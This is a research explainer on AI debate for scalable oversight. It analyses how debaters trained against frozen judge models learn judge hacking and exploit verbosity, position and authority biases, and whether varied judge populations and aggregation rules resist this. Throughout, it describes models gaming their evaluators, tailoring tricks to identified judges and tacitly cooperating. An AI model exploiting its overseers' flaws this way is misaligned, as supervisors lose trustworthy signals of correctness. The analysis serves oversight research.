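# Training AI debaters against varied populations of judge models

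## AI debate and the weakness of a single judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not settle alone. Two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the model that the judge picks as the winner. A debater that practises against the same judge for long enough may learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses instead of learning to argue for what is true. One suggested remedy is to train debaters against many judges that differ from each other, so that a trick that works on only one of them earns little reward overall.

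### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original debate game, a zero-sum contest between two agents. Each agent states an answer to a question, and then the two take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that decides the question, not every consideration about both places. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot tell a good move from a bad one can still count the score after two strong players finish a game.

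The theoretical argument for debate models the judge H as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. If one agent offers an answer x and H checks it, they can solve problems in the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the question becomes whether some x exists that H accepts against every possible y. With polynomially many turns and perfect play on both sides, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably far larger. However, the proof lets the designer choose a judge to fit the problem, while a real judge makes errors that the designer did not choose.

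With real judges, the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues called empirical. If that holds, an agent that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether the claim holds beyond easily checked facts, and whether people could judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

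The 2018 experiment already showed this problem on a small scale, as agents searching for moves that worked on a fixed judge found its weaknesses. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two agents, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With randomly chosen pixels the judge was right 59.4% of the time; with debate the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that agents could reveal only nonzero pixels, which meant the honest side could not point to the empty space where part of an 8 should be.

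### When the verdict becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and slightly adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from another model's judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to debate. One player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. If a fraction r of the judge's votes favour the solver, the solver receives a score of r and the critic receives 1 − r.

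The judge in such experiments is usually frozen, meaning that its weights do not change during training. It therefore keeps making the same mistakes, while every update pushes the debater towards outputs that the judge rates highly, whether or not the rating is deserved. Judge hacking occurs when a model raises a judge's approval by exploiting its errors, without becoming more correct. Training encourages this because convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, as Google DeepMind's own summary of the experiment notes.

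Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, recorded judge hacking in a simple setting with no opponent. Wang trained small models on grade-school word problems and rewarded them according to a frozen judge's confidence that the final answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers the judge accepted on problems outside the training set rose from 65% to 93% over 150 steps, while the share that were actually correct fell from 61% to 44%. When Wang rewarded actual correctness instead, the same model improved by about five percentage points, so the training recipe could teach some arithmetic.

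A hacked answer can look ordinary. In one of Wang's problems, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The judge, the strongest in Wang's main set, accepted the solution. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) attributes failures of this kind to judges scoring how plausible a solution looks when they don't have the right answer.

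An opponent should help here, since a critic only has to write out the sum, but the critic's reward comes from the same judge. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Strict word limits curbed this, and with them debate training resisted hacking better than training without an opponent. Still, Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless something restricts the players.

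### Noise and bias

How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether they are random or systematic, which an overall error rate doesn't show. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, defines errors as random if, among outputs that deserve the same reward, they are unrelated to the question or the response. Errors are systematic if they depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

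Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let a judge wrongly accept a share p of wrong answers and wrongly reject a share q of right ones. If both errors are random, a right answer earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − p − q.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, J is 0.5. The training signal is half as strong as a perfect judge's, but it still favours right answers, and no rewording of a wrong answer will earn more than 0.3. Now suppose the 30% of wrong answers that the judge accepts are exactly those that cite an expert. The error rate is the same at the start of training, but a model that learns to cite an expert every time will get full marks for wrong answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with systematic errors of this sort, in which training slowed down, stalled or collapsed depending on the type of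 error.

This is also why asking one judge repeatedly helps only partly. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate and averaged the votes. If the noise in each vote is independent, averaging cuts it to roughly a third. But averaging does not reduce a judge's preference for long critiques, because that preference affects all eight votes.

Researchers have catalogued many such preferences. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes one earlier benchmark that measured twelve types. Three come up constantly:

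- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. Testers rewrite an answer so that it means the same thing at greater length, then check whether the judge likes it better. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this weakness in recent judges that read images as well as text, and found it worse than their sensitivity to order.
- Position bias is a preference that depends on which answer comes first. Reversing the order exposes it.
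- Authority bias is too much trust in famous names, citations or stock phrases such as "studies show", whatever the logic around them. The definition comes from *BiasScope* (2026).

Some of these biases are harder to deal with than others. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had each judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, and capped the length of arguments. Swapping the order requires little beyond the extra reading, but a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. Authority bias looks harder still to address, since honest debaters also cite sources and banning citations would hurt them too.

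Human judges have a similar problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to use padding, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to have a lasting effect. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side on average, although none of the four devices had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers kept a manipulation only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so the debates were not a random sample of rhetoric. Still, it is a little worrying for the many-judges idea that manipulations selected for their effect on models also swayed people.

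### Varying the judge

The idea of using more than one judge has been around since AI debate was first proposed. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, which is grading an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), still lists pooling the judgments of several human raters as an open question.

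Training against varied judges extends this idea. The designer assembles a judge population, the set of judges whose verdicts serve as rewards, and assigns different debates to different members. Judge quirks are exploitable errors that only one judge or a few make. A debater that relies on a quirk wins when it meets a judge that has it, and gains nothing or loses when it meets the others. There are four obvious things to vary in the judges.

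Judges can differ in their underlying model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions for illegitimate shortcuts. Gemini flagged 26.4% of them, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Gemini and Claude also agreed closely on individual cases, so having both in a population might add less variety than one would expect from models made by different companies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias also differs between model families, so a correction tuned to one family may not suit another.

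Changing a judge's prompt or grading rubric can greatly change its rulings, even when the model stays the same. Zhou told a judge to recompute the solution before ruling, and it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the same model had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. This shows the benefit of a better prompt, not of variety, since a designer who knows which prompt is better should presumably use it everywhere.

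Personas and injected biases are easier to produce, because one model can act as many different judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both in judging debates, but did not train any model on the verdicts. A persona gives the judge a background through demographic attributes in its prompt, so the same model might read a debate as a retired engineer or as a young teacher. An injected bias is a specific error that the designer deliberately plants. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Such a judge should lean towards the claim that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, and away from the claim that it restricted an existing market. Injected biases are useful for training because the designer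 knows exactly which judges have the flaw and can check whether a debater has started to exploit it.

### Accurate verdicts and rewards that resist exploitation

People who propose several judges may want more accurate verdicts at test time or a training reward that is harder to exploit, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. Accuracy can be measured by counting how often the judges are right on a fixed set of debates. Testing whether the reward is harder to exploit requires training a debater against the judges for a long time, then checking whether it became more correct as its reward went up.

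The aims differ because fixed debates reveal only the judge errors that happen to arise, while training pushes debaters to find and exploit them. The strongest judge in Wang's main set accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training. Across twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end, but the starting figure gave little indication of how badly a judge would be fooled.

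The gap could be wider with several judges. If three judges share an exploitable error that ordinary debates seldom trigger, their majority vote will look excellent on a fixed test set, but a debater that learns to trigger the error will beat all three at once. An error common to most or all of a population is a shared flaw, and adding more judges who have it does not help.

Most research on debate concerns test-time verdicts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) said that their experiments gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method, and they used judge accuracy as a proxy for how well it would work. Khan and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing debate under training pressure. They generated several arguments, kept the one that a model rated most persuasive, and showed the resulting debates to judges whose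 preferences had played no part in the selection. Those judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging, but picking the best of sixteen samples applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning. Carro and colleagues caution that their debaters argued fixed, assigned claims, so the results concern average cases and not the worst claims an adversary could find.

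Flaws that judges share are a particular concern. Zhou trained a model against its own verdicts until it produced convincing wrong answers, and judges from two other model families also accepted those answers at a higher rate. A panel that passed an answer only when judges from all three families accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

Varied judges should make exploiting any one judge's quirks less effective, but it is unclear what a debater will learn instead. Arguing for the truth may become the easiest way to win, because it is the one thing that most of the judges reward. Or the debater may learn averaged exploitation, which means using arguments that raise the population's average verdict without being more correct. For example, if seven in ten judges favor a confident tone, the debater will still benefit from sounding confident. No published experiment appears to have trained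 debaters against a deliberately varied population of judges and measured which of these happens. The evidence is mostly indirect, from debaters trained against one judge and from other fields where people varied the training conditions or the graders.

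## How training against many judges would work

The training loop that Kenton and colleagues used with one judge needs few changes to work with a population of judges. One model can still play both debaters under different prompts, the judges' weights can stay fixed, and correct answers can be used only for evaluation. Only the scoring of finished debates has to change, but small choices in how to score them determine which tricks training rewards.

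### The training loop

Before training, the designer chooses the judges, gives each a sampling probability, and sets a few others aside as held-out judges that never score a training debate. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Sample a question.
2. Let debaters A and B argue it. In a solver-and-critic debate, A writes a solution and B criticises it, perhaps with a rebuttal from A. In a debate over assigned answers, each side defends its own.
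3. Draw one or more judges at random, without telling the debaters which.
4. Collect a verdict from each judge drawn, or several verdicts if a judge's votes vary from one reading to the next.
5. Combine the verdicts into a number r between 0 and 1, using an aggregation rule such as the mean. A receives r and B receives 1 − r.
6. Update both debaters by reinforcement learning.
7. At intervals, run fresh debates before the held-out judges, and check answers and verdicts against the ground truth. Neither result feeds back into training.

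A renewed search in early December 2026 found no published experiment that runs this full loop. Carro and colleagues say existing debate experiments use one judge per debate.

Step 7 needs to check both approval among held-out judges and correctness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes an early version of the held-out test. Strategies that debaters learned in training also helped them convince an untrained GPT-4o judge, and carried over better than the strategies of models trained without an opponent. But persuading a new judge doesn't show that an argument is good, because it may exploit a flaw the judges share. If approval rises among the training judges but not the held-out ones, the debaters have probably learned to exploit quirks of the training judges. If it rises among both while correctness stalls or falls, they have found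 something that most judges get wrong.

Kenton and colleagues counted a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient as hacking. The coefficient is 1 when a judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated to it. With many judges, one could compute it for each and see which ones the debaters were exploiting.

### One random judge or all of them

Let p_i be the probability that judge i picks A after reading a given debate, and w_i the probability of drawing that judge. If every judge scores the debate and the trainer takes the weighted average, A's expected reward is

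m = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n.

Now suppose the trainer draws one judge at random and uses only its vote. The vote comes from judge i with probability w_i, and that judge favours A with probability p_i. Summing w_i p_i over all the judges gives m again. So for any debate, one random judge and the whole population give the same expected reward.

The basic form of reinforcement learning multiplies each debate's reward by a term that depends only on the debate and the debater's weights, so a noisy reward that is right on average also produces an update that is right on average. This assumes that the draw of the judge doesn't depend on the content of the debate and that the debaters can't tell which judge they got.

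Using the vote of one randomly chosen judge is noisier than averaging votes from all the judges, but it takes less compute. If five equally likely judges each have a 0.6 chance of picking A, a single random vote has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The mean of one vote from each judge has a variance of 0.048, five times smaller, but requires five times as many readings. Kenton and colleagues already had the same judge read each debate eight times. Eight readings by eight personas of one model would take about the same compute, while eight separate models would also need much more memory.

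Averaging helps less when judges make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for this. If each of K judges is wrong with probability e, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

The variance falls to 1/K of a single judge's when ρ = 0 and doesn't fall when ρ = 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average ρ of 0.39. At that value, nine judges reduce the variance about as much as two independent judges would.

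The correlated part is worse for training than the formula suggests. The formula treats the question as random, but within a single debate a shared error systematically shifts most of the p_i in the same direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained without debate, replaced a single evaluator with several. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

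### Five judges and a trick

A small example shows which tricks still work when results are averaged across judges. Suppose there are five equally likely judges, each of which gives an honest argument a 0.6 chance of winning.

Suppose a debater finds a trick that raises its chance with the first judge to 0.9 but lowers its chance with each of the other four to 0.5. The mean is (0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.58. This is 0.02 below the mean for honest argument, so training slightly discourages the trick. With the first judge alone, the trick would have raised the debater's chance by 0.3.

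If the trick doesn't change the other four judges' scores, it raises the mean by 0.06, to (0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.66, and the debater learns it. Adding more judges would shrink this gain but not remove it. With fifty judges it would be 0.006, which might be too small to stand out from the noise in a short training run, but nothing would train the debater against using the trick.

In general, take a trick that gains g with a share w of the population and loses l with the rest. It pays when

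w × g > (1 − w) × l.

If a trick gains 0.3 with each judge that falls for it and loses 0.1 with each judge that doesn't, it raises the mean score once more than a quarter of the judges fall for it. Suppose one judge in five does. If the designer replaces one of the four sceptical judges with a near-copy of that judge, the trick's effect on the mean goes from −0.02 to +0.06. Adding judges therefore doesn't protect against the trick unless enough of them mark it down.

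Tricks that win over one judge without hurting the debater's chances with any other may not be rare. Liu and colleagues screened their manipulated debates for roughly this pattern, regenerated any that failed, and ended up with 64 that passed, across four stories and four rhetorical devices. Some of these manipulations may have slightly lowered the probability that other judges gave the debater's side, since a small drop can leave a verdict unchanged. Still, it seems unwise to rely on the other judges to penalize such tricks.

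The worst case is a flaw that all the judges share. If a trick adds 0.2 with every judge, the mean rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and so does the minimum. No way of combining the verdicts will reveal a problem, because the judges all agree. A gain of 0.2 is larger than the effects Liu and colleagues found in people, where their rather uncertain estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points. But they applied each device by prompting, whereas training would keep searching for stronger ones.

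A debater can also combine honest arguments with tricks. If a better honest argument adds 0.05 with every judge and a neutral trick adds 0.06 on average, training will reward both, and the debater may use the trick even when defending a correct answer. This makes averaged exploitation hard to detect from accuracy alone, at least until a question comes up where the trick is enough to win.

### Normalizing rewards within a group

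Many reinforcement-learning algorithms rescale rewards before using them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, the trainer samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) gives the formula for a response's advantage, which sets the direction and size of its push on the model:

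advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, but they also sampled several continuations from the same point in a debate, such as several critiques of one solution. A version with many judges would therefore already have groups of continuations to compare.

Subtracting the group mean preserves the equivalence between sampling and averaging, but dividing by the standard deviation breaks it, because the divisor depends on the verdicts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with win-or-lose rewards, the sizes of the advantages depend only on the number of wins and losses in the group. Each winner's advantage is the square root of losses divided by wins. If two debates in a group of eight win, each winner gets 1.73. If seven win, each winner gets 0.38 and the one loser gets −2.65. If all eight win, every advantage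 is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

The result now depends on whether the debates in a group share a judge. If each debate draws its own, one may score higher than another only because its judge was more lenient. This adds noise, but in a large group all debates have the same divisor, so the mean across judges still determines which arguments gain. If the whole group faces one judge, the comparison is fairer, but each judge's preferences are rescaled differently.

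The rescaling can reward a trick that leaves the mean unchanged, because a judge that the trick fools completely casts less varied votes and so gains influence. Suppose a trick raises the probability of a favorable vote from 0.6 to 1 for the first of the five judges and lowers it by 0.1 for each of the other four. If half the debates in a large group use the trick, the first judge's votes have a standard deviation of 0.4, so dividing by it turns the gain of 0.4 into 1.0. The other judges' votes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each loss of 0.1 becomes a loss of about 0.2. Averaged over the five judges, the trick now comes out ahead by about 0.04.

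With a full panel, the trainer can normalize rewards before or after combining them. GRPO normalizes the combined reward. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant for training on several rewards, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses that variant to train a model that turns music into code, explains that if the rewards are added first, those that vary most can dominate the total. For example, a judge that gives only zeros and ones would outweigh one whose scores stay between 0.45 and 0.55.

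Separate normalization gives the cautious judge as much influence as the others, but it also inflates preferences that hardly matter. Suppose a trick gains 0.02 with four judges and loses 0.3 with the fifth, so that the mean falls by 0.044. If the judges report exact probabilities and half the group uses the trick, normalization turns every judge's scores into +1 and −1. Four judges then favour the trick and one opposes it equally strongly, so the combined score strongly favours the trick. The effect would be much smaller if the judges cast noisy votes instead. *GDPO* reports that separate normalization prevented a training collapse in mathematics, but the method was designed for rewards that measure different things, while judges in a debate all estimate the same thing. The simplest option may be to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the reward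 linear.

### Mean, median, minimum and variance penalty

The designer can also choose to use the median or the lowest score instead of the mean. Another option is a variance penalty, which subtracts some multiple of the variance between judges' scores from the mean, so that a debater gets a lower reward when the judges disagree.

The table shows how much a debater's reward changes under each rule when it switches from honest argument, which scores 0.6 with all five judges, to a trick. The penalty here is five times the variance. If it were less than about 4.2 times the variance, the trick in the second row would still earn more reward than honest argument.

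| Effect of the trick on the five judges | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 with one, −0.1 with four | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| +0.3 with one, no change with four | +0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| +0.3 with three, −0.5 with two | −0.02 | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.79 |
| +0.2 with all five | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The median filters out a quirk that only a minority of judges has, but it also filters out whatever the minority gets right. In the third row, for example, three gullible judges outweigh two that see through the trick. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports 27 cases in which a three-judge panel checking factual claims wrongly committed to one side when the evidence conflicted. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these cases, and in the other 13 two judges outvoted a third that had not taken a side. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric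 Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges repeated 82 of 83 confident mistakes made by a grading model called Jev.

If the verdicts are plain votes, the median is a majority vote, which rewards a debater more than the mean does for exploiting a flaw the judges share. For example, if the flaw raises every judge's chance of picking A from 0.6 to 0.8, A's mean score rises by 0.2, but its chance of winning a majority of five independent votes rises by 0.26, from 0.68 to 0.94. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about supervising more capable systems, Voudouris (2026) makes the general point that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify biases that the jurors share.

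The minimum and the variance penalty cause problems in debate because there are two debaters, although they look safest in the table. Both are familiar from reward-model ensembles, where only one model receives the reward.

Suppose A's chances of winning with three judges are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so B's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If each debater receives its own minimum, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.1. These rewards add up to 0.6 instead of 1, and the missing 0.4 is the gap between A's best and worst judge. The judges' disagreement therefore lowers both debaters' rewards. The variance penalty also lowers both, but by less, giving A 0.52 and B 0.19. The mean gives them 0.67 and 0.33, and the median gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so those two rules keep the game constant-sum.

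The case for debate depends on the debaters having opposed interests. If both lose reward when the judges disagree, both gain by avoiding whatever splits the judges, which may include the evidence that would settle the question. Suppose a critic finds a real but subtle error. Pointing it out raises the critic's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.9 with four judges, but the fifth can't follow the point and stays at 0.4. The critic's reward rises by 0.4 if it is the mean across judges, but not at all if it is the minimum. Tacit cooperation is presumably easier to learn when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because an update that keeps the judges in agreement can raise the reward in both roles.

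A designer could restore the constant sum by giving A its minimum and B whatever remains, so each would get 0.5 in the three-judge example. But B's reward would then be its chance with the judge most favorable to it, so B would only have to fool one judge. Suppose A is the solver, B is the critic, and five judges each give A 0.6. A trick that gains the critic 0.3 with one judge would raise its reward by the full 0.3, even if it made the other four judges less favorable to the critic. Critics were already the problem in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, so a rule that protects against the solver's tricks but rewards the critic's looks like a poor choice.

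These rules also take more compute. One random judge gives an unbiased estimate of the mean, but can't be used to estimate the minimum or the variance. The lowest of five votes is also a poor estimate of the lowest of five probabilities. If each judge has a 0.6 chance of picking A, all five pick A only 8% of the time, so A would score zero in the other 92% of cases. Having each of five judges read the debate eight times would give usable estimates, but that is forty readings per debate.

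Training could also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence, which AISI lists as an open question for human raters. This could help when confidence tracks accuracy, but it would also give extra reward to arguments that make a judge confident in the wrong answer.

### If debaters can tell who is judging

Averaging over judges protects against their quirks only if a debater must use the same argument on every judge. Suppose each of five judges has its own quirk, and the trick that exploits it raises the debater's win probability by 0.3 with that judge but lowers it by 0.1 with each of the others. A debater that can't tell the judges apart loses 0.02 on average by using any of these tricks. A debater that knows who is judging can learn all five tricks and use the matching one each time, which raises its win probability to 0.9, so the varied population gives no protection.

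The debater doesn't need to be sure which judge it faces. If it guesses correctly with probability q, using the trick that matches its guess changes its expected reward by 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive when q exceeds 0.25. Random guessing among five judges gives q = 0.2, so a faint clue could be enough.

Such clues can come from several places. In one of the formats that Khan and colleagues studied, the judge asks questions between rounds, and the length, vocabulary or preoccupations of those questions could easily reveal which model is judging. Debaters can also identify a persona if they can read its prompt. The subject can be a clue too, because if one judge handles all the geometry problems, a debater can learn that judge's quirks as a way of writing about geometry. And if training uses one judge for a thousand steps before switching to the next, the debater can adapt to each in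 turn without identifying any of them.

Some of these leaks are easy to close. Kenton and colleagues' judge gives no output until the debate is over, and Carro and colleagues did not disclose their judges' beliefs to the debaters. A designer can also draw judges independently of the question and mix them throughout training. If the whole population scores every debate, debaters have no individual judge to identify, which is probably the best reason to use a full panel instead of one random judge.

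The trainer can also test for leaks by showing each debate's transcript to judges that weren't drawn for it as well as to the one that was. If debaters regularly do better with the judge they drew, after allowing for some judges being more lenient, they are probably tailoring their arguments to that judge. In robotics, policies trained in varied simulations can also learn to infer which conditions they are in, but that inference is often useful because a robot should walk differently on ice.

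### Letting an opponent overwrite the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a defence against judge errors that uses no extra judges. It is part of the theoretical research on debate, in which the debaters break a hard question into simpler ones until a person can answer them. Irving assumes that this person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

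Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that marks some of the possible questions. Whenever the human judge is asked a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any he likes. The only restriction is that the rule can mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ.

If both play perfectly with unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors. A false statement that would have won through the judge's mistakes now fails, because Bob can mark the questions the judge gets wrong and put in the right answers. But Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, which makes true statements harder to defend. Alice therefore needs an argument with enough independent support to survive those replacements.

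Irving's protocol gives a worst-case guarantee, whereas random judges only change the average reward. No aggregation rule in the table catches a flaw that adds 0.2 with all five judges. Irving's protocol allows for a flaw that everyone shares, provided the questions that trigger it make up less than ε of the total. But random judges work with existing training methods, while a rule covering every possible question is too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up, with a reset every time. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ would check that he doesn't mark too many. However, Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

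The harder problem, which Irving leaves open, is choosing μ. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally face, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. A person may answer 99% of questions from the natural distribution correctly and still fail on nearly everything debaters ask, if the debaters have learned to ask strange questions that make up less than 1% of that distribution. A guarantee based on the natural distribution would then be of little use.

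The distribution of questions the debaters ask is easier to observe, since we can record them. But assuming that people are rarely wrong on those questions is much more optimistic. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots, and if they do, the error rate on the questions they choose may be far above ε.

A very broad distribution causes the opposite problem. A commenter on Irving's post imagines a judge that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, with μ spread evenly over all programs. The answers that bear on any one program make up so small a share of μ that Bob can overwrite all of them. Similarly, if ten questions out of a million equally likely ones are relevant to Alice's claim, they make up 0.001% of μ. With ε at 1%, Bob can overwrite the answers to all ten, and Alice loses even when she is right. This assumes that Bob chooses his rule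 after hearing the claim, and the commenter asks whether he does.

It is also unclear how to set ε. The researcher Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε for questions with no known answers to compare against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes produce better answers for comparison, if μ is known. The alternative, which Irving called not amazing, was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful for the intended work and then lower it a little.

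Disagreement within a varied set of judges could provide a lower bound on their average error rate. If two judges disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 5%. The true average could be much higher, because errors that both judges make don't show up as disagreement.

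## Debate training against one frozen judge

The best evidence on how debaters change over long training comes from experiments with a single judge. In the most informative one, Kenton and colleagues kept the known right answers out of training so they could see when the judge's approval no longer matched the solver's accuracy. Adding an opponent stopped some of the tricks they observed but led to others. Varied judges would be most useful against the tricks that an opponent doesn't stop.

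### Setup and rewards

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, and a smaller Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and the researchers kept half of them for validation. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. The weaker model was then supervising a stronger one, just as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

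The researchers compared debate with two kinds of training that have no critic. In plain RLAIF, the judge reads only the solution. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. RLVR's results give a rough upper limit for debate and plain RLAIF. Debate would be most useful on problems without known answers, where a judge is needed and RLVR can't be used.

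In both RLAIF and debate, the judge votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, its reward is 0.75, and in a debate the critic's is 0.25. A critic that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. Both players reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

The trainer picks one turn at random from each debate to train on, so about half of each batch trains the solver and the other half trains the critic.

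### Why eight votes don't remove bias

Let p be the probability that the judge votes for the solver after reading a particular transcript. If p is 0.6, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 0.49 with one vote to 0.17 with eight. More votes bring the reward closer to p, but p reflects only the judge's opinion of the transcript, which can be wrong.

Suppose a wrong solution written in a confident tone has a 0.9 chance of winning each vote. With one vote, the solver gets full reward nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. With eight votes averaged, it gets close to 0.9 nearly every time. The extra votes make the reward less noisy, but the wrong solution still earns 0.9 on average.

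Averaging votes may even make small tricks easier to learn. A trick that raises p from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the expected value of a single vote by about a fifth of that vote's standard deviation, but it raises the expected average of eight votes by more than half of that average's standard deviation. Honest improvements become easier to learn for the same reason, so this isn't a reason to avoid averaging. But it does mean that repeated votes don't protect against judge hacking.

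Instructions didn't remove the judge's biases either. The judge was told in its prompt to ignore persuasive language and warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist. In debates, it was also told that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

The table gives the highest accuracy that each method reached on the validation problems.

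| Method | Basis of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| RLVR | Program checks the answer | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR. This figure is rough because there was only one RLVR run, and the four debate runs used different word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

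The difference after the peak matters more, because the researchers used the correct answers to find each run's peak, and a developer without those answers couldn't. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, so someone watching only the reward would have kept training and ended up with a worse model. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell steadily. Under debate, that correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

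Slower learning could explain some of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will presumably also take longer to learn how to hack the judge. Solvers also learned different tricks in debate than in RLAIF, which suggests that slower learning isn't the full explanation, but an RLAIF run at the lower rate would have made the comparison cleaner.

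Judge hacking also carried over well to new problems. With RLVR, the reward on training problems ran well ahead of the reward on validation problems, as expected if the model was partly memorising. With a judge, the gap was much smaller, and it grew much less than the RLVR gap when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

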